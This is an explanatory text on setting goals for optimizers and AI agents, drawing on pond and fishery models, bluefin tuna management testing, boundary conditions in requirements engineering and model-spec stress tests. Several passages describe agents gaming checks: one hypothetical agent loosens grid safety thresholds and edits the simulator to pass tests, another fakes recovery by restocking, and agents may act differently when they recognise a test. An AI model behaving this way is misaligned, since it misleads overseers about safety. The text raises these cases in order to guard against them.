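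An author can either average the outcomes of many runs and then score the average, or score each run and then average the scores. The two methods always agree when the score is a weighted sum, but they can lead to different plans when it uses floors, products or squared penalties. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) compares a plan that averages 1.5 per step on each of two goals with one that averages 1. The plan with the higher average scores zero in every run. This happens if, for instance, each run yields 3 of one goal and 0 of the other, and the score is their product.

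The difference matters especially for stability, because averaging removes the swings the score should measure. Suppose a herd alternates between 50 and 150 deer, and half of the simulated runs start high and half start low. The average across runs is 100 deer every year, so the herd looks perfectly steady. In each run, however, the standard deviation is 50, so temporal stability is only 2.

Scoring the average makes sense when people will use a plan many times and the results add up, as *Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation* (2024) reports from the earlier survey. An example is a company that stocks a thousand ponds and cares only about its total harvest. Scoring each run is better when each outcome matters separately. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) gives the example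 of a patient, who cares about the result of their own treatment and not the average patient's. Scoring each run also suits a lake, because its managers get only one run.

Developers may score the average without meaning to, since it is the more common choice in reinforcement learning with several goals, according to *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021). Many standard methods add the immediate reward to the value of what follows, and a nonlinear score of a whole run doesn't split into those two parts.

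In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) add a third option, which is to score every step. They simulated a company that assigns three workers to three toxic tasks each day for 30 days. On the most toxic task, the least experienced worker absorbs about 56 units a day and the most experienced about 17.5. The scores drop sharply when a worker exceeds about 25 units in a day or 400 in a month.

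Scoring each day mostly kept workers on tasks that suited their skills. Scoring each month led to rotation, which kept everyone near 400 but sometimes broke the daily limit. When the score used average monthly exposure, the schedule protected the two experienced workers at the third's expense. Combining all three scores did so even more often. Mertens and colleagues used a different learning method for each score and only three random seeds, so the methods may explain some of the differences.

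The score helps explain the sacrifice because it follows an S-shaped curve that is almost flat far above the limit. Raising a worker's monthly exposure from 800 units to 1,600 lowers the score by less than a thousandth of a point. If the penalty were the square of the excess over 400, the larger exposure would carry nine times the penalty. An author who wants to protect every worker, or every species, should avoid a curve that flattens out as things get worse, or should set a separate floor for each.

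### Unknown thresholds, floors met on paper and endless checking

All these forms require numbers that people may not have. In the pond, cycles begin at K = 1 + 2m/(1 − m), where m is the predators' death rate, and nobody would know m exactly. The setting of 2.99 is stable if m is 0.5, but the pond would cycle if the true rate were 0.3% lower. The setting of 2.14 would remain stable until the rate was more than 27% lower. Uncertainty about a threshold is therefore a reason to widen the margin, not to leave out the floor. Even a wide margin on the return rate may not protect against large shocks.

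An agent may also appear to meet a floor without actually meeting it. The hypothetical coding agent described by Marklund and colleagues loosens the power grid's safety thresholds, then modifies the simulator so that its software still passes the safety tests. The pond's agent could restock the predators after each disturbance and record a quick recovery. The objective's author can forbid each trick after discovering it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible tricks to list in advance. Putting the instruments, models and records outside the agent's control would help, as would having someone else measure recovery while restocking is paused.

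Even a bounded goal can lead to unlimited effort if the agent has to be certain of success. Halving the error of a fish count typically takes four times as many samples, but an agent scored on its probability of success still gains by raising it from 99% to 99.9%. Pihlakas imagines an agent that spends all available resources confirming that it has never caused harm, and proposes diminishing returns for safety checks too. However, if checking has no downside for the agent, even a tiny gain is worth pursuing. The text therefore needs to specify a level of confidence that counts as enough, such as 95% from the monthly survey, or a fixed limit on checking.

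### When people should decide

In Zhou and colleagues' scheme, a system can choose to ask a question, request confirmation or refer a decision to a person, as well as carry out the task. One of these actions may be right when every other option violates a constraint, or when the system can't tell which constraints apply. The simulated company had a similar problem, since no schedule could keep every worker safe. Mertens and colleagues conclude that the employer needed more workers or better protection, neither of which the scheduling program could provide.

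Because the conflict is hidden, the people in charge may not have considered any trade-off beyond the turning point, which gives the agent another reason to ask them. When it reaches that point, it could present a few settings and let them choose. For the pond, these might be K = 1.5 (0.67 predators, return rate 0.25), K = 1.8 (0.89 predators, return rate 0.17) and K = 2.14 (1.07 predators, return rate 0.10).

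Steps that are hard to undo, such as introducing a new species, should also need approval. Zhou and colleagues suggest that agents should prefer reversible actions and keep planning separate from acting, so that people can examine a plan before anything happens. Marklund and colleagues propose that designers keep revising the objective while the agent works, using their own observations, the agent's questions and what the agent learns from its surroundings. The designers then have less to get right at the start.

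People can't answer every question, and if an agent asks too often, they may start approving requests without reading them. Zhou and colleagues therefore propose measuring how often a system needlessly refuses or refers decisions. Questions alone also won't catch slow damage, because an agent managing a forest may see no reason to ask while fuel builds up. The text should therefore also set review dates that apply even when nothing has gone wrong.

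For the pond, the author could ask for an average of 0.8 to 1.0 predators over each five-year period and a return rate of at least 0.12 after the loss of a tenth of the prey. The wardens would take both measurements. The agent could change only the food supply, by at most 5% a year, and would have to stop and ask before exceeding the highest level already tried.

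## Finding the conflict before deployment

An instruction to stop at the highest level already tried protects a system only if somebody has tried the right levels. Developers can look for a conflict between goals in a simulator or on a small plot before an optimizer takes over the real system. They will find it only if the trial goes past the level at which the goals begin to conflict.

### A sequence of tests

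The easiest test is to optimize each goal alone and record what happens to the other. If both searches lead to the same setting, the goals don't conflict over the range searched. In the predator–prey model, the result depends on how much food the trial allows.

| Range of K tried | Most predators | Fastest return |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to 1.4 | K = 1.4 (0.57 predators, return rate 0.18) | K = 1.4 (0.57 predators, return rate 0.18) |
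| 1.1 to 4 | K = 4 (1.50 predators, return rate −0.06) | K = 1.43 (0.60 predators, return rate 0.27) |

In the narrow trial, abundance and stability appear to agree, since the correlation between predator abundance and return rate at K = 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 is 0.96. In the wide trial, the conflict is immediately visible, because the populations cycle at the setting with the most predators at equilibrium.

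Tian ran a version of this test in CEDAR, but a search scored on only one goal can harm the other for a negligible gain. A fairer version accepts any setting within 1% of the best and picks the one that is best for the other goal. In the fishery, this raises the stock from 500 tonnes to 550 and the return rate under fixed effort from 0.20 to 0.22. But in the pond, with K limited to 4, it lowers K only to about 3.88, and the populations still cycle.

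If the two searches disagree, the tester can next map the frontier between them by setting a floor on the return rate, finding the most predators it allows, then raising the floor and repeating. A floor of 0.05 allows 1.20 predators. Each further increase of 0.05 lowers that number by about 0.13, until a floor of 0.25 allows 0.67. Maximizing a weighted sum of the two goals would find none of these compromises, whatever the weights, because the pond's frontier is a straight line.

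The tester should also strengthen the optimizer and let it move the system further. Suppose a warden starts at K = 1.2 and may add 5% more food each year. Predator numbers and the return rate both rise for four years. The return rate starts to fall in the fifth year, and the populations begin to cycle in the nineteenth. A planner with no limit on yearly changes could add enough food to cause these cycles on its first day. A four-year trial with the warden would therefore be poor evidence for giving the planner control of the pond.

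Scarcity, delay and shocks need separate tests. A tester who never made energy scarce would have approved the agents that drained the shared reserve.

Delay can destabilize a fishery that looks safe with perfect information. Suppose the agency takes 20% of the stock each year but relies on a survey that is τ years old. At a stock of 500 tonnes the growth curve is flat, so a small displacement x changes only through the catch:

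dx/dt = −0.2x(t − τ).

The stock returns smoothly if the survey is less than about 1.8 years old and overshoots if it is older. If it is older than about 7.9 years, the swings grow. If the agency takes 10% instead, the stock settles at 750 tonnes, and small displacements die out however old the survey is.

Shocks should vary in size, because a lake that recovers from a small addition of phosphorus may not recover from a large one.

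Finally, the trial should run longer than the optimizer's intended horizon. Ten rounds would usually have been too few to see Grok's agents empty the energy reserve. A tester who can't run a longer trial can at least record how much fuel, stock or reserve remains at the end, and check whether it is shrinking.

### Testing harvest rules in simulated fisheries

Fisheries scientists already combine many of these tests in a procedure called management strategy evaluation. They build a set of simulated fisheries, called operating models, each with different assumptions about how the fish breed, die and move. In each simulated year, the computer generates imperfect survey data, the harvest rule being tested sets a catch limit from those data alone, without access to the true stock size, and simulated boats take the catch. After several simulated decades, the scientists compare how large the catch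 was under each rule, how much it varied and how low the stock fell.

The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) used this procedure for Atlantic bluefin tuna, in work that began in 2014. Atlantic bluefin form an eastern and a western stock, which spawn in different places but mix in the open ocean. ICCAT's *Atlantic Bluefin Tuna MSE* (2022) describes 48 main operating models, which combine

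- three assumptions about how many young fish join the stocks,
- two about spawning ages and natural deaths,
- four about the rough number of fish in each area, and
- two about how far to trust the data on fish length.

One assumption about young fish is that the productivity of both stocks will shift ten years into the future. The scientists gave more weight to the assumptions they considered more plausible, and built another 44 models for less likely cases. They ran each rule 48 times in each of the 48 main models, producing 2,304 simulated 30-year futures for each rule.

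ICCAT's member governments had four objectives, with separate ones for a safe stock and a steady catch. Each stock should have at least a 60% chance of being healthy in year 30, meaning that it is at least as large as the size that gives the maximum sustainable yield and boats are not overfishing it. The chance that its spawning stock falls below 40% of that size in years 11 to 30 should be at most 15%. Catches should be as high as possible. The catch limit should rise by no more than 20% and fall by no more than 35% from one setting to the next.

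Four candidate rules remained by late 2022, after the developers of two others, including one that used artificial intelligence, withdrew them. All four set catches from indices of abundance, such as surveys of larvae and catch rates in particular fisheries:

- *BR* takes a fixed share of an average of all the indices for each area, compared with a reference year.
- *FO* estimates the biomass and applies the cautious fishing rate F0.1 that Canada had chosen for cod.
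- *LW* tries to keep a constant ratio between the catch and the relative size of the spawning stock.
- *TC* predicts the biomass in each area from an assumed rate of mixing and takes a constant share.

The developers adjusted every rule until it gave roughly a 60% chance of a healthy stock, so the rules differ mainly on the other measures. The table gives the results when the agency resets the limit every three years. "Lowest stock" is the low point of the spawning stock in years 11 to 30, as a fraction of the size that gives the maximum yield. Stocks stayed above the figure shown in 85% of the weighted runs, so that figure has to be at least 0.40.

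| Rule | Yearly catch, west / east (thousand tonnes) | Change in limit, west / east | Lowest stock, west / east |
|---|---|---|---|
| BR | 2.46 / 41.3 | 10.5% / 18.7% | 0.40 / 0.41 |
| FO | 2.51 / 37.8 | 17.4% / 19.9% | 0.42 / 0.41 |
| LW | 2.22 / 37.9 | 17.7% / 20.3% | 0.47 / 0.39 |
| TC | 2.39 / 36.0 | 8.5% / 11.9% | 0.37 / 0.35 |

TC kept catches steadiest but failed the safety test in both areas. BR caught much more in the east and passed, though only just.

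The tests also revealed a conflict within the stability objective. When the catch limit could fall by at most 30% every three years, all four rules failed the safety test at the 60% setting. Allowing cuts of up to 35% let BR and FO pass, with little effect on long-term catches or their usual variation. As with sablefish, protecting boats from sudden cuts had slowed the response to a declining stock.

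A small change in the safety objective greatly reduced catches in the west. When the scientists adjusted a two-year version of TC to lower the permitted risk from 15% to 10%, its average catch over 30 years fell by 7% in the east but by 70% in the west, from 2,360 tonnes to 710. Western catches also became less steady. About a tenth of the operating models start with the western stock close to the danger level, and TC had to protect the stock even in those models to meet the stricter standard. Someone choosing between 10% and 15% without testing both in the models would have had no reason to expect such a large drop in catch.

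Some improvements involve almost no trade-off. Butterworth and Rademeyer (2022), in *BR CMP as at end August 2022*, report that an adjustment that damps changes in the catch limit reduced BR's typical variation by about 25%, with hardly any loss on the other measures.

ICCAT (2022) adopted BR with a three-year cycle. When the abundance index falls below a threshold, the rule allows a smaller share of the fish to be caught, which helps a depleted stock recover. A two-year cycle had done better on almost every measure, with smaller changes in the catch limit and a larger safety margin, but would have required more frequent negotiations. The agreement also requires scientists to check every year for circumstances that the simulations didn't cover, and to finish a full review by 2028.

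The process is slow. According to De Augustinis (2026), in *Pacific bluefin tuna will get some help*, countries adopted a harvest strategy for the species at a meeting in September 2026, after ten years of research and mediation. Pacific bluefin had fallen to 2.6% of its historic population, and the strategy automatically reduces catches if the stock declines again. Countries at the same meeting failed to agree on a strategy for three other tuna species.

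### Boundary conditions in software requirements

Simulations find conflicts by sampling many possible futures, but software engineers can sometimes derive them from the wording of the goals before anyone builds the system. Two requirements may be compatible most of the time but impossible to satisfy together in certain circumstances. *Managing conflicts in goal-driven requirements engineering* (van Lamsweerde, Darimont and Letier, 1998) introduced the term "divergence" for this weaker form of conflict. A circumstance that produces a divergence is called a boundary condition.

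Carvalho, Degiovanni and colleagues (2023), in *ACoRe*, give the definition in terms of a set of goals and the known facts about the world. A circumstance B is a boundary condition if

1. B, the facts and all the goals cannot be true together,
2. dropping any one goal makes the rest compatible with B, and
3. B doesn't merely restate that the goals are not all met.

The usual example is a pump that removes water from a mine. If methane is present, the pump must be off at the next moment to avoid an explosion, and if the water is high, it must be on at the next moment to avoid a flood. A controller can satisfy both goals for years if the two dangers never coincide. The goals conflict if the water is ever high while methane is present, which is called the boundary condition.

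The pond has a boundary condition too. Suppose the wardens want at least 1.0 predators and a return rate of at least 0.1. If the predators' death rate m is 0.5, every K from 2 to 2.14 satisfies both. For other death rates, the goal for predators requires K to be at least 1/(1 − m), and the goal for the return rate requires K to be at most

m(1 + m) / ((1 − m)(m + 0.2)).

Both limits can be met only if m² is at least 0.2, so m must be at least about 0.447. If a mild winter lowers the predators' death rate by more than about 11%, no amount of food will satisfy both goals. The wardens might easily overlook this condition, because fewer predator deaths seem like a good thing.

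Programs can search for such boundary conditions if engineers write the goals in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "next" and "until". Degiovanni, Molina and colleagues (2018) used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies candidate formulas and keeps the most promising. It found boundary conditions that related methods could not generate and handled larger specifications. *Structural Similarity of Boundary Conditions and an Efficient Local Search Algorithm* (2021) presents a faster search, and *Identifying Boundary Conditions with the Syntax and Semantic Information of Goals* (2022) builds the conditions from the goals themselves. The 2022 paper also notes that one conflict can have several boundary conditions, so an engineer may receive several descriptions of the same problem.

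ACoRe also proposes repairs. It makes small changes to the goals, searching for a version close to the original that no longer conflicts under the known boundary conditions. Carvalho and colleagues tested it on 25 specifications and obtained repairs for all of them. Its genetic algorithms came close to three of the eight repairs written by hand. For the mine, it can produce both obvious repairs, which are to keep the pump off whenever there is methane or to run it whenever the water is high. A person still has to choose between them, because the first risks a flood and the second risks an explosion.

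Most people write goals in ordinary language, and language models can now do much of the translation into logical formulas. *LTLGuard* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) combines small open-weight models with a program that checks whether the resulting formulas are consistent. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports that current models translate accurately enough to be useful in practice without special training, but that they often reversed an if–then statement in one requirement.

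Writing a conditional goal backwards can hide a conflict. An engineer might write "if there is methane, the pump is off" as "if the pump is off, there is methane". A pump that runs all the time would satisfy both the reversed goal and the goal of running the pump when the water is high, so a checker would find no conflict and the mine could explode. Engineers should therefore test each formula on a few concrete cases before trusting a report of no conflict.

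Some tools work with a particular plan instead of every possible future. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) describes an assistant that computes the smallest groups of goals that no plan can meet together. In the paper's example, someone wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match. Cooking and the match both need the evening, so the assistant identifies that pair and shows that dropping either one resolves the conflict.

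All these methods work only with goals that a system either meets or fails to meet. "As many predators as possible" sets no threshold, so the wardens would have to choose numbers first. This is another practical reason to replace open-ended goals with floors and ranges.

### Stress-testing the rules for language models

Companies that develop language models also write specifications, but in prose, with principles too broad to express in temporal logic. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) looked for conflicts between such principles by asking many models the same difficult questions.

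They started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, a language model wrote a request that forces a choice between the two values. In one example, a user wants a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats, so the model must choose between following the task and giving sound business advice. The researchers also generated versions in which the user clearly favours one value. After removing refusals and incomplete texts, they had more than 410,000 requests, and selected a varied set of about 300,000.

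Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale from 0, for an answer that strongly opposes a value, to 6, for one that strongly favours it, then scored every answer on it. The researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores, using whichever of the two values divided the models more, and counted 1.5 or more as high. If only two models answered, scores of 1 and 4 would just reach that threshold.

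More than 220,000 requests produced significant disagreement between at least two models, and more than 70,000 divided most of the models. To test whether disagreement indicated faults in a specification, Zhang and colleagues checked the answers of five OpenAI models against the company's published specification. Three language models judged by majority vote whether each answer complied. All five models failed or received an "ambiguous" verdict on 1.1% of random requests, compared with 5.1% of requests where OpenAI's models disagreed strongly. The rate rose from 0.7% at the lowest level of disagreement to 9.7% at the highest.

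In some of these cases, the specification contradicted itself. It requires models to assume that users have good intentions, but also to avoid giving dangerous information. A model can't do both when a request could come from either a researcher or someone planning harm, because answering would give out dangerous information and refusing would mean not assuming good intentions.

Disagreement between models only helps choose which cases people should read first. Even at the highest level of disagreement, a majority of the judges accepted at least one of the five answers in about 90% of cases. Models can also agree on a case that reveals a conflict. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, a case where Zhang and colleagues see a conflict between factual accuracy and the commitment in the specification to present any point on the spectrum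 of opinion.

Pairs of judges agreed on about 68% to 77% of the answers. One judge accepted a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution, saying it contained nothing false, while another rejected it because the omission made it inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues treat such disagreements as useful evidence of unclear wording. The disagreements also make the failure rates less certain. If one judge's objection were enough to count an answer as a failure, all five models would fail in 49.4% of the high-disagreement cases.

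Stronger models have since replaced all twelve, so the percentages are out of date, but the method would work with newer ones. It could also test an objective for a nature reserve. Developers could give several models the same instruction and the same simulated pond, then compare how much food each chooses. If one settles at K = 1.5 and another at K = 2.9, the instruction probably doesn't specify how to trade abundance against stability. The two language models in Tian's search settled on different trade-offs, which hints that this can happen.

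### When the tests are wrong

A simulator can have sound code and still misrepresent the system it models. Independent reviewers found no substantive problems in the code for the bluefin simulations, but in 2025 a new genetic method changed the estimates for the western stock. The method estimates the number of adults from how many close relatives turn up among sampled fish. According to ICCAT's *BFT-Bluefin tuna (Thunnus thynnus)*, it raised the median estimate of the stock's size in 2016 from about 0.7 to about 1.0 times the size that gives the maximum yield. The new estimates were within the range that the operating models had covered, but the models had centred on a smaller stock.

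The scientists couldn't agree whether this counted as an exceptional circumstance, so they calculated catch limits for 2026 to 2028 with both the adopted rule and a version adjusted to the new data.

| Area | Previous limit (tonnes) | Adopted rule | Adjusted rule | Limit set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | 2,726 | 2,568 | 2,963 | 3,081.6 |
| East | 40,570 | 48,403 | 45,191 | 48,403 |

In the east, the governments took the higher of the two figures (ICCAT press release, 2025). In the west, they went above both, agreeing on an increase of 13% when the adopted rule called for a cut of about 6%. ICCAT (2025) justifies the western limit by a provision that a catch of up to 120% of the rule's figure is not an exceptional circumstance. The agreed limit of 3,081.6 is exactly 120% of the rule's figure of 2,568. The European Union objected that this stretched the scientific advice to the maximum.

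The western limit is only 4% above the adjusted rule's figure, so it may do little harm if the genetic estimate is right. But the 2022 simulations tested the rule at the limits it set, so they could not show what would happen if governments treated the margin for error as extra quota. Testers should therefore simulate both the ecosystem and the people who will apply the rule, including the exceptions they are likely to make.

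Unlike a harvest formula, an AI agent may recognize a test and behave differently than it would in use. A simulated pond with round numbers and no other users is easy to recognize as a test. An agent might also tamper with the simulator, like the hypothetical power-grid agent of Marklund and colleagues. Realistic records, a simulator outside the agent's control and a small supervised deployment reduce these risks. A collapse in a test shows that the agent can cause one, but good behavior is weaker evidence of safety because the agent may have been responding to the test.

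No set of trials covers every combination of conditions. The bluefin scientists built 48 operating models from four uncertainties, but ten uncertainties with three options each would require 59,049. Testers have to choose which combinations to simulate, and they will tend to choose conditions they have already thought of. The search for boundary conditions can suggest others.

### Slowing recovery as a warning

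Once an optimizer moves beyond the tested range, monitoring may reveal a threshold before the system crosses it. Some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. Each year's deviation then resembles the last year's more closely, and the deviations grow larger. Ecologists look for both of these early-warning signals.

In the fishery example, raising a fixed quota from 0 to 90 tonnes lowers the return rate R from 0.40 to 0.13. The correlation between one year's deviation and the next, approximately e^(−R), rises from 0.67 to 0.88, and the stock's variation rises from 11% to 20%. The rise in correlation would be hard to detect even with 30 years of perfectly accurate surveys at each quota. The two estimates would have standard errors of about 0.14 and 0.09, so a difference of 0.21 could easily be due to chance.

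Some lakes have shown warning signs before they changed. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a review, describes sediment from a lake that flickered between clear and turbid water for years before it became permanently turbid. It also describes an experiment in Wisconsin in which researchers gradually increased predation by fish-eating fish. As the lake approached the change, the measurements varied more, and each became more similar to the one from the day or year before.

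But early warning signals often fail. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) reports this problem in lakes. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) points out that some abrupt changes come without a warning, and that whole classes of systems always show the signals even though no abrupt change follows.

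The simple models show how both errors, missed shifts and false alarms, can happen. A lake at a steady load of 0.07 can turn turbid after a single storm, with no gradual slowing of its recovery beforehand. In the fishery, rougher weather alone could raise the stock's variation from 11% to 20% without affecting its return rate. The year-to-year correlation would stay at 0.67, so checking both variation and correlation would help to rule out that false alarm.

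Managers can get a clearer answer by testing recovery directly. In the pond, they could remove a tenth of the prey from a small enclosure, time the recovery, and repeat this after each increase in food. Recovery would speed up until K reached 1.43 and then start to slow, long before the cycles began at K = 3. A manager who stopped increasing the food when recovery first slowed would have fewer predators than the pond could safely support, but the pond would still recover from disturbances.
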